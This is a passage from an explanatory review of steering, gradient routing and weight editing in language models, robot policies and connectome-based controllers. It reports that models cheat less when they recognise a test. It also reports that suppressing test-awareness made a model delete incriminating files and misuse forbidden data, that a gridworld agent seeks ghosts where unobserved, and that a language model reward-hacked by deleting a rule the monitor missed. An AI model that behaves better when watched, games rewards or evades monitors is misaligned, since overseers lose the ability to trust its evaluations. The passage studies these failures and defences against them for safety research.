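That is a reasonable reading, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The random directions were a fair comparison for the other autoencoder directions, but a weaker one for the vectors from contrasting descriptions because the researchers did not standardize those vectors' lengths. They also tuned the steering strength by hand and excluded garbled answers. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the written reasoning that usually comes before such an action. Steering may have impaired the model's reasoning rather than just making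 the situation seem real.

In longer simulated conversations, suppressing a direction for "fake or suspicious content" similarly made the model more likely to follow harmful instructions. In one scenario, it used private data marked "do not use" and stated that doing so broke the rules. The researchers saw no sign that the model had begun pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that suppressing such directions again increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internals largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

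The effects may be growing. In a small experiment from November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). The experiment covered only one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But this pattern would make models look better behaved in tests than they are in ordinary use.

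For Fable's sister model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The objection seems right, because a count of how often a model recognises a test doesn't show whether the results are better than they should be, or by how much. Steering experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5 can give a rough estimate of this effect.

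### Some behaviours steer better than others

A method that works on one behaviour can fail on another. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B by adding steering vectors at one layer. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour. For comparison, they also tested Llama with only an instruction to behave that way.

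| Behaviour | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen tendencies a model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This fits the success of capping, which returns a model to the character it plays by default. The ranking of the categories is less certain than the table implies, because it seems to depend on the strength of steering. When the same study varied that strength, character types reached some of the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misalignment peaked lower.

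The behaviour generally grew stronger as steering increased to a low or moderate strength, then weakened as the text became incoherent. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, against about 88 for instructed ones, and were also much less relevant to the question. A designer can't easily predict which behaviours will respond to steering. The distance between the positive and negative examples used to build a vector had almost no correlation with its success (−0.045). Using more examples helped, and in a test on a vegan persona it allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

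The study steered *toward* misaligned behaviour. Steering raised the score for making things up by more than 60 points over instruction, which shows how easily someone with access to a model's internals could make its behaviour worse. The result doesn't show that subtracting the same vector would make the model more honest. Bas and Novak cite earlier findings that models are often easier to steer in one direction than the other, and that some vectors produce the opposite of the intended effect.

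Steering can also disturb safety properties unintentionally. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, suppressing vectors that concerned only whether a situation was a test made the model more compliant with harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview (*Section 4b*), steering toward peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions during tasks. Steering toward frustration, paranoia, or a cautious or perfectionist character had the opposite effect. A developer who steered a model to sound calmer could easily make it more reckless, and a test of its tone would not reveal this.

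### Who sets the normal range

The limit for the Assistant Axis depends on the roles, questions and percentile that researchers chose, and on a language model's judgement of which answers were in character. The range is centred on the character that the developer's training produced, so the cap helps preserve any faults in that character. Lu and colleagues therefore treat building a good character and keeping the model in it as separate problems.

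They also did their work in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recalculated the axis for Qwen in 31 languages. The cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate calculations of the axis agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so sampling error explains only a small part of the difference.

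Qwen's average ordinary answer lay above the English limit in English but below it in all 30 other languages, and usually further below in languages with less text on the web. The English cap would therefore correct the answer to an ordinary question in Swahili but not the answer to the same question in English.

Yoo and colleagues measured these positions without running the cap, so the effect of the extra correction is unknown. It might help, because models are easier to jailbreak in languages with less training text. When the team steered Qwen toward the assistant in nine languages at the strongest setting, the share of answers giving clearly harmful help fell from 51.1% to 22.9%, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. But constant correction could make ordinary answers worse, and Lu and colleagues used English benchmarks. Yoo and colleagues suggest setting separate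 limits for each language.

Separate limits would address a difference that someone has already measured. Lu and colleagues set their limits using answers to single questions, from models that did not reason step by step and were much less capable than the best models of the time. A model that spends hours on a programming task may produce activations unlike any in that sample. The cap would then change harmless activations as if they were drift, or leave dangerous ones unchanged because their projection happened to be high. Developers would need to measure the range again for each new kind of use.

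Users can't tell from a conversation whether the model is being steered. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would, in a narrow set of cases, use steering and altered queries without telling the user, to avoid helping develop frontier AI models. People learned of the hidden steering only because Anthropic disclosed it. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction, and users now see when the system switches them to an older model. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes the revision.

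## A robot policy steered through its own neurons

Unlike a chat model, which acts only through text, a robot changes what its camera shows next every time it moves. An agent's *policy* is the program that chooses its movements. Many recent policies are neural networks, so researchers can steer them by changing their activations. An early attempt steered a simulated mouse in a maze, a much simpler agent than a robot.

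### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the empty corner. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

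About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or *channels*, of 16 by 16 numbers, laid out roughly like the maze. The team found 11 channels whose high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's choices, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

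The team could also partly redirect the mouse by setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, which made it act as if there were cheese at the matching spot. Changing one channel scored 0.647 and changing all 11 scored 0.695 on a measure based on the probability of each move towards the target. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

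Subtracting a steering vector, the difference between activations with and without cheese, made the mouse less likely to seek the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Another vector, which pointed to the top-right corner, worked only when added.

Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, also led the work that brought activation addition to language models that year. More recently, Srivastava and Aqlan looked for where OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion parameters, represents its goal in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026). A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces a movement, which OpenVLA outputs as several tokens. They ran their tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

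Adding a fixed vector to the instruction's tokens at layer 8 made the robot carry out a different task in 12 of 18 runs. At layers 12 to 20, fixed vectors and one-off replacements of activations failed in all 158 runs. By those layers, most of the information that determines the first movement token has passed from the instruction to the last token of the prompt. Changing that token alone isn't enough, because the later movement tokens can still draw on the unchanged instruction. Replacing the activations at every movement token at layer 24 redirected 15 of 18 runs. So the goal of a much larger policy can still be changed, but which tokens to change depends on the layer.

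### Ten neurons chosen by their words

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* presents CTRL-STEER, a method intended to change how a robot controlled by OpenVLA moves while it carries out its assigned task. CTRL-STEER extends a method from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025).

Both methods act on the small network in each transformer layer, whose output is a sum over its neurons,

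$$\sum_i m_i v_i.$$

Here $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, which depends on the input, and $v_i$ is a fixed *value vector*. OpenVLA is built on a language model, so multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix shows which words the neuron makes more likely. A neuron that mostly promotes words such as "up" and "above" is a candidate for raising the arm.

CTRL-STEER takes the 20 tokens each neuron promotes most and averages their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them), weighted toward likelier tokens. For each of the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", it picks the five neurons whose averages are closest to that word's embedding. The researchers then removed neurons with mixed meanings by hand and kept ten.

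This selection needs no robot data, but it doesn't test how a neuron affects the arm. Häon and colleagues had already found on a real robot that neurons for "low" and "slow" produced the lowest and slowest movements, but with neurons for "high" and "fast", the robot moved much as it did without steering.

### Setting the strength at each step

Häon and colleagues held the chosen neurons at one constant activation for the whole task. CTRL-STEER instead measures the arm's actual height or speed at every step, and the error $e_t$ is the target minus this measurement. The height target is twice the arm's starting height, and the speed target is 30 centimetres per second. A PID rule turns the error into a strength,

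$$\alpha_t = 4\,e_t + 0.5\sum_{\tau=0}^{t} e_\tau + (e_t - e_{t-1}),$$

which the controller keeps between 0 and 20 and uses as the new activation of all ten neurons.

Suppose the arm starts at 1.0 metre, so its target is 2.0, and it has risen to 1.1 by the next step. The errors are 1.0 and 0.9, and the new strength is $3.6 + 0.95 - 0.1 = 4.45$. If the arm stays at 1.1 metres, the sum of errors adds another 0.45 at every step, and the strength reaches its limit after about 35 steps. Engineers call this *windup*, and it is a risk whenever a controller can't reach its target. Using one strength for all ten neurons is also questionable, because it drives any "down" neurons among them as hard as the "up" neurons.

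The second controller is a small network that sets each neuron's own strength. It learns by trial and error, and its reward is the arm's height or speed at each step plus a bonus for completing the task. Its inputs are the ten neurons' activations, how these changed since the last step, the strengths it last applied and how much of the episode has passed. The team trained a separate controller for each task, starting from the PID rule's behaviour. The controller adds about 12% to the time OpenVLA takes per step.

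### Success rates and the missing change in height

The main test covered 40 LIBERO tasks, with 20 runs of each. The averages over the four groups of tasks are as follows.

| Steering | Success, height test | Mean height | Success, speed test | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8% | 0.79 m | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 m | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
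| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.8% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

Only the strongest fixed setting in the speed test produced the lowest figure, 1.8%. The policy did the tasks about as well with a fixed strength of 5 as with the PID rule, so feedback looks much better only when compared with a fixed setting that is far too strong.

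On these tasks, neither controller achieved its goal. Steering didn't raise the arm's average height, and the arm's speed stayed below half the target. The paper argues that the effect doesn't show in averages because the arm spends much of each task low or nearly still. But the 95th percentile of height, which excludes those phases, was about 0.90 metres with or without the controllers.

The learned controller improved task success, but this isn't evidence of successful steering, because its reward included task success and the team trained it separately on each task, an advantage the unsteered policy did not have. With 800 runs per condition, the gain of 2.5 points in the height test could easily be chance. The gain of nearly 5 points in the speed test is harder to attribute to chance. When the team trained the speed controllers without starting from the PID rule, average success was 71.0%,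 about the same as with no steering.

The paper illustrates its method with a robot putting a mug into a microwave. Strong fixed steering lifts the mug into the top of the microwave, while the learned controller reduces the steering in time to avoid this. But in the height results for that task, the success rate was 50% without steering, with the best fixed setting, and with each of the two controllers.

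Results were better on a second benchmark, BridgeData V2, where the learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second and the success rate from 40% to 48.9%. Steering at a fixed strength of 20 raised the speed further, to 25.2 centimetres per second, but the robot succeeded only 14.9% of the time. This is the best evidence that adjusting the steering strength can make a robot faster without making it fail more often.

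The neurons themselves are probably the main weakness. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, tested fixed "up" neurons in a later version of OpenVLA. At a strength of 10, the robot carried objects slightly lower on the two main tasks, and at 20 it never completed either task. The arm could go higher, since training just 256 parameters for height raised it by about 120 millimetres on one of those tasks, with 92% success across the two.

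Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found the same weakness in another policy. Steering with value vectors kept the lift below 10 centimetres in about 74% of runs but never produced a lift of 20 centimetres or more. In the linear model, the problem is in $B$, because the input hardly moves the arm in the wanted direction, and feedback cannot make up for that.

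### Feedback through the world

A single camera image shows how high the arm is but not how it is moving, just as the pictures of Li's worms did not show how the worms were moving. If the gripper is at 40 centimetres in one image and 42 in another a tenth of a second later, it is rising at 20 centimetres per second. OpenVLA starts each forward pass from the current image alone, so no neuron in that pass can hold the arm's actual speed.

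A forward pass produces the next movement command, and a steering vector can make that command larger. The arm's actual speed also depends on its motors, its load and anything in its way. To control speed, a system has to let the arm move, measure its speed and correct the next command. This feedback loop runs through the robot's surroundings, whereas A-LQR's runs from one layer to the next within a single forward pass.

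Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe this loop mathematically. The policy's activations determine an action, the action changes the physical state, and the new state determines the next activations. They prove that a linear read-out of an ideal set of activations could predict a future height or force, but the read-out has to change with the planned actions. The best steering direction also generally depends on the current state. A vector that speeds up an arm in open air may have a quite different effect when the arm is pulling a drawer.

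The PID rule handles some of this by measuring the real arm. The learned controller has no such measurement after training, because height and speed were used only in its reward. It still responds to the world through its activations, which change with the camera image. But if a heavy object slowed the arm, the PID rule would register a larger error, while the learned controller would respond only if the slowdown changed the activations of the ten neurons.

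### More access than in the worm

Like Li's worm agents, CTRL-STEER's controller learns from behaviour. Li's agents could only switch one light on or off, whereas a controller in OpenVLA can set any of about 350,000 neurons, each to its own value. The experimenter can also restart the same scene as often as needed.

CTRL-STEER uses little of this freedom. Li and colleagues first screened their worms for a response to light and then recorded the effects of random flashes. The robot researchers could do the equivalent in simulation by setting candidate neurons at random and keeping those that raise the arm. They could also repeat their test with ten random neurons, just as Li's team repeated theirs with randomly timed light. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the words attached to the neurons matter.

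The worm agents also still received camera input after training. One set of agents could guide a worm to any point the experimenters chose, whereas a CTRL-STEER controller works only on the task it was trained for.

### Why a ruler makes steering easier

Height and speed are convenient targets because an instrument outside the network can measure them at every step. CTRL-STEER also reports the "area above threshold", which adds up the arm's height above a set level over the whole run. This measure can mislead because an arm that hovers or gets stuck in the air scores well. In a second policy, X-VLA, strong fixed steering raised the score from 162 to 627, while the average height fell slightly and the success rate dropped from 59% to 25%.

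The learned controller's reward has a similar weakness. Suppose a run ends when the task is done, and the reward at each step is the arm's height in metres. Hovering at 1 metre for 900 steps gives a total of 900. Finishing after 200 steps at the same height gives 200 plus a bonus for finishing. With a bonus of 100, the smallest the team tried, the total is 300, a third of the reward for hovering. Tcheng and Zhu reduce this problem by weighting the height at each step by the horizontal distance the arm covers in that step, so hovering in place gives no reward. Faults of this kind are fairly easy to find by watching the arm.

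Sensors can also measure some parts of safety, such as collisions. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham (2026) found that measured distances and recent movement predict collisions better than signals from the navigation policy. A guard that blocks risky forward moves cut collision steps by 62% to 98%. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) likewise puts a collision filter outside a robot arm's policy.

Buurmeijer and colleagues steered a robot's choice between objects that people can easily label as safe or unsafe. When asked to pick something for a blender, the robot took a banana rather than a metal fork in all 50 runs with steering, compared with 52% of runs without it. But the researchers had decided beforehand which object was safe, and they say their method does not guarantee safety.

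Harmlessness in general has no such label, because whether an action is harmful depends on the situation and on what people have forbidden. Srivastava and Aqlan told OpenVLA *not* to do a task, and it did the task anyway in 79% of runs, about as often as it completed tasks it was asked to do. They also trained a probe to read the robot's goal from its activations. The probe flagged every run in which the robot did the forbidden task, but also all 25 in which it stalled and did nothing wrong. It was detecting the task named in the instruction, so searching the instruction for the word "not" would have worked equally well.

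Honesty is even harder to measure, because checking answers against the facts can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake or detect a true answer chosen to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Without such examples, nobody can properly test a proposed sensor.

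A controller for honesty would therefore have to rely on an internal estimate, and feedback can hide the estimate's errors. Suppose the estimate and the true value both start 4 below the target, and each push of 1 raises the estimate by 1 but the true value by only 0.5. The controller pushes until the estimate reaches the target, which leaves the true value 2 short. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, gives a formula for this remaining error. In tests on small transformers, where the true value was known, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual final error. A ruler would be enough to find this error in a robot arm's position, but finding it in honesty would take the labelled examples that Smith and colleagues say are missing.

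## Changing weights and architecture instead of activity

Labelled examples of bad behaviour are scarce during training too. Developers who want a model without some capability, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses, can rarely find every document that teaches it. *Gradient routing* is a training method meant to work with few labels. It confines what a model learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network, which the developer can then delete. This is the closest artificial counterpart to rewiring a worm's nervous system. But a geneticist chooses which connection to add, while the developer chooses only which data can change which weights, and training determines the rest.

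### Masking the gradients

Training uses *backpropagation*, an algorithm that calculates each weight's *gradient*, which is how much a small change in that weight would alter the model's error. Training then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, so what the model learns about viruses, for example, can end up spread across the whole network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradients by a *mask*, a set of numbers that depends on the training example. A 0 in the mask blocks learning by setting the gradient to zero, whereas a 1 leaves the gradient unchanged.

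In a simple example, a model's prediction is the sum of two weights, $w_1 + w_2$, and the developer reserves $w_2$ for a capability that may have to be removed. Both weights start at 0, the right answer for an example of this capability is 1, and the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$. Both gradients are then −1, so one step of ordinary training with a learning rate of 0.5 raises both weights to 0.5 and makes the prediction correct. Deleting $w_2$ leaves a prediction of 0.5, so half the capability remains.

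With routing, the model still predicts with both weights, and backpropagation still gives gradients of −1 and −1. The mask for this example, (0, 1), turns these into 0 and −1. So $w_1$ stays at 0 while $w_2$ rises to 0.5, then 0.75, and on towards 1. Deleting $w_2$ then removes everything the model learned from this example.

Suppose a later example of the same capability is unlabelled. No mask applies, but $w_2$ already gives nearly the right answer, so the error is small and $w_1$ barely changes. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. It is the main reason to prefer routing to *data filtering*, which leaves the labelled examples out of training. A filtered model has learned nothing about the capability when it meets an example the filter missed, so training on that example updates all its weights.

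In real networks, Cloud and colleagues apply the mask to activations, with one line of code for each layer:

$$x = m\,a + (1 - m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a).$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $m$ is the mask, and $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but counts as a constant in gradient calculations. The layer's output is $a$ for any mask, so the mask affects only learning.

Routing can also prepare a model for steering. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that, in its middle layers, the gradients for predicting the word "California" reached only one of the numbers in the residual stream. After training, raising that number made the model write about California. The number had also become associated with words that were not routed, including "Oregon" and "Sacramento". The researchers chose the steering direction before training, while most steering methods require searching a trained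 model for one.

### An agent that can tell when nobody is checking

Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent on a five-by-five board. A run ends when the agent reaches either the square with a diamond, which it should reach, or the square with a ghost, which it should avoid. The trainers can tell which one the agent reached only if that square is under *oversight*. The agent's input shows which squares are under oversight, so it can behave differently where the trainers can't check.

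An ordinary reward fails here. It was −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for any other ending, so reaching a ghost without oversight earned the same reward as reaching a diamond. The agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to head for nearby ghosts otherwise. Developers worry that language models that recognise tests could behave the same way.

The routed agent has two small *expert* networks and a gate that mixes their outputs. When the trainers see the agent reach a diamond or a ghost, only the matching expert learns from that run. Runs whose endings they don't see update the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the gate so that only the diamond expert acts. With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with 30%, and it was still somewhat useful with 1%.

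Training still rewards the agent for reaching unseen ghosts, so the full network still learns to seek them. Routing places that behaviour in a part of the network that researchers can switch off. This works because the task divides neatly into two behaviours, either of which can guide the agent alone. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that an agent often won't act coherently after losing a part. The method would also be hard to apply to a model that used the same parts of its network for honest and dishonest answers.

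### Removing knowledge from language models

For language models, Cloud and colleagues add spare neurons, route the unwanted material into them, and delete them after training. They first tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, treating every story that mentioned trees or forests as unwanted. When only some of the unwanted stories were labelled, routing removed more than filtering did, but it made the model worse at the other stories. When all the unwanted stories were labelled, filtering produced the removal that was hardest to undo by retraining.

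In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". Deleting the target region at first hurt predictions of ordinary web text slightly more than predictions of virology text, but a short round of training on ordinary text repaired most of the damage. The team then retrained the model on two virology texts to see how easily the knowledge would come back. Even after this retraining, the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability in virology text than before the deletion, compared with 3% less in ordinary text. The virology knowledge had evidently collected in the target region, but someone trying to keep it from a determined user would want a much bigger gap.

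*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes *selective gradient masking*, an improved version of gradient routing from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It masks the gradients of the weights themselves, so that text labelled as unwanted updates only the weights reserved for it. For some of the text known to be harmless, the method sets the reserved weights to zero, so the model learns to work without them. All other text updates the whole network.

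Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used masking to remove its knowledge of biology. Masking removed more of this knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did, and more than a strict filter that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It also preserved more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. However, the model learned everything else more slowly, as if 5% or 6% of the computing power had been wasted.

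The team then tried to teach the biology back:

| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The low figure for unlearning suggests that it mostly hides knowledge that is still in the weights. Masking did about as well as never training on the material, although its slightly weaker general performance may explain part of the result.

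In a separate test, a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and Spanish was the material to remove. When 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled, the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million Spanish tokens. This leakage was smaller in larger models, but the largest one tested had only 64 million parameters.

### Modules that switch on and off

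Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested the idea at up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject, so that a layer's main processing step becomes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

$E_1$ is the general part, which is always on. The other $E_i$ are modules, and each is switched on or off by setting $m_i$ to 1 or 0. Training on virology text always updates the virology module, but updates the general weights only some of the time. Roland and colleagues used four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and so got 16 possible versions of a model from a single training run.

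In the main tests, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering, and producing five versions took a fifth as much training. *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a filtered model, also worked about as well as filtering, and they are simpler and already widely used. GRAM did better when several modules were on at once and when labels were missing. With half the labels missing, the GRAM model predicted the removed subject only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA.

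Even 60% is a lot of training. The figure overstates how much virology is left, because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is general English and general science, which nobody wants to remove. For the same reason, prediction scores can't settle whether a model could still help someone make a pathogen. Larger models fell further behind their unrestricted counterparts on removed subjects, but they still performed better on those subjects than smaller models did.

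Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that none of the company's production models uses GRAM and that it may never be used in one. Nobody has yet worked out how well the separation lasts when developers train such a model to follow instructions. Many large models now use a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) aims to move hazardous knowledge in these models into experts that a developer can remove.

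### Routing away a habit of cheating

The flaw in the ghost and diamond experiment also appears when developers train real language models. In *reward hacking*, a model earns its reward in a way the developers did not intend. If they penalise the cheating that a monitor catches, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced this problem in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return both its solution and the code that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed or by deleting the rule against reusing numbers, and the monitor detected only the first. With a penalty for detected cheating, the model stopped faking the check but deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts, and the monitor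 detected no cheating.

The team's own method, GRAFT, does not change the reward. Attempts that the monitor flags update only a set of extra neurons, while all other attempts update both that set and a second set that the model keeps. The model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training. Deleting the first set of neurons reduced this to nearly zero, and the model solved 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When the researchers trained the model without restricting flagged attempts to the first set, it still cheated in about 22% of attempts after they deleted that set.

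GRAFT often leaves a model worse at its intended task than a penalty does, partly because the neurons that the developer deletes can hold useful skills. It also fails if the detected cheating has too little in common with the undetected kind. Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which a penalty backfires, so the comparison doesn't show how often developers would need the method.

### Preventative steering

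Another way to keep a trait out of the weights comes from Chen, Arditi and colleagues' 2025 work on *persona vectors*, which are steering vectors for traits such as flattery or making things up. In *preventative steering*, the developer adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it before anyone uses the model, whereas the obvious use is to subtract the vector while the model runs. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a version that adds the vector at one layer for every token.

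The usual explanation for why adding a flattery vector during fine-tuning prevents flattery, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives, is that the weights no longer have to learn the trait. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain answers with a flattery strength of 3, and the model starts at 0. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change until they supply the 3. If the vector supplies it instead, the weights have no error left to correct, and the strength returns to 0 when the vector is removed. If the vector supplies only 2, the weights learn the remaining 1, which stays after the vector is removed. This explanation is probably incomplete, since adding the vector does not always make the flattering text easier to predict.

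The method uses stimulation to rewire the network. The developer adds an input to the activations, as in steering, but does so during training to influence how the weights change. The input is removed before the model is put to use, so only its effect on the weights remains. Activation capping, by contrast, has to run on every token. Stimulation and rewiring are harder to separate in a living brain, because synapses can keep changing while an electrode delivers current.

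A faulty vector could therefore do lasting harm. If the flattery vector also contained some friendliness, training might make the model less friendly to compensate, and the model would stay that way after the vector was removed. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that the original work did not check whether the trained models still refused harmful requests, although ordinary steering can weaken refusals. In the number puzzles, preventative steering reduced but did not eliminate cheating, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT.

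### A fruit fly's wiring as a controller

A more literal way to borrow from biology is to use a connectome as the network's architecture. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a controller called FlyGM from the wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. At each step, sensor readings enter at the sensory neurons, activity spreads along the fly's mapped connections, and the output neurons drive a simulated body.

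The connections stay fixed, with strengths based on synapse counts and signs based on each neuron's neurotransmitters. Training adjusts the mappings from sensors to neurons and from neurons to joints, a set of properties for each neuron, and a shared rule for updating activity. The controller first learned to imitate an existing controller and then improved through reinforcement learning.

Brunton and colleagues made a simulated fly walk with a worm's connectome, so we can learn little about the wiring from walking alone. Jin and colleagues therefore trained other networks in the same way. One kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections but shuffled which neurons they linked, and another was entirely random. The table gives the fly's heading error in degrees.

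| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring, real strengths and signs | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Shuffled wiring, all connections equal | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random wiring, all connections equal | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

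In the main comparison, the result for sharp turns is 8.29 degrees with the fly's wiring and 13.55 with the shuffled network, but only the fly's wiring had realistic connection strengths and signs. With all connections equal, the fly's wiring gets 11.00. This makes the gap about half as large, but the fly's wiring still does better in every column, so the pattern of connections does seem to help.

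Why it helps is less clear. The map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings, so the controller's trained output stage has to perform the nerve cord's function. Shuffling also destroys general features, such as the short-range clusters found in most brains. Testing a network with similar clusters but otherwise random connections would show whether anything specific to flies matters.

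Churchland and Garcia-Ojalvo (2025), in *Reinforcement learning in densely recurrent biological networks*, did the opposite with the worm, keeping the connectome's layout and training the strengths of its connections. Their simulated worm had to collect 36 pieces of food laid out in patterns such as a pentagon. With its original connection strengths, it missed most of them. One version of their search method made small changes to many connections, and its worms ate 32.7 pieces on average. Another version penalized each altered connection and changed under 1% of the network, but its worms still ate over 13% more than those from a standard evolutionary search.

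Their controls were other search methods and a version that started from random connection strengths, which did worse. They did not test a different wiring, so the study can't show that the worm's layout is especially good for this task. The random start is also a weak control, because it drew strengths uniformly between −20 and 20, which probably made typical connections much stronger than the real ones.

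Neither study tested safety. FlyGM's sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity, unlike those in the random network. Jin and colleagues suggest this makes the controller easier to interpret. That would matter for safety if it let someone predict the effect of an intervention. To test this, one could silence the neurons that biologists associate with turning and see whether the simulated fly stopped turning.

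The worm study came close to measuring a side effect of training. Its simulated worms have a circuit for avoiding walls, and a failsafe in the program kept them inside if training damaged that circuit. Churchland and Garcia-Ojalvo report that the failsafe rarely acted. Comparing how often it acted before and after training would have shown whether learning to find food had made the worms worse at avoiding walls. The penalty on altered connections is a promising way to limit such side effects, but even a small edit can do harm. Inserting a single synapse stopped real worms from learning a new preferred temperature.

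### Saving and restoring weights

Geneticists and surgeons add or cut a few connections, and they usually know which ones. They can seldom reverse the change. A neuron killed with a laser, for example, does not grow back. Fine-tuning can change every one of a model's billions of weights at once, but the developer can undo the changes completely by loading a saved copy. At two bytes per weight, a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. Researchers can delete part of a model, test it, restore it and delete a different part in one afternoon.

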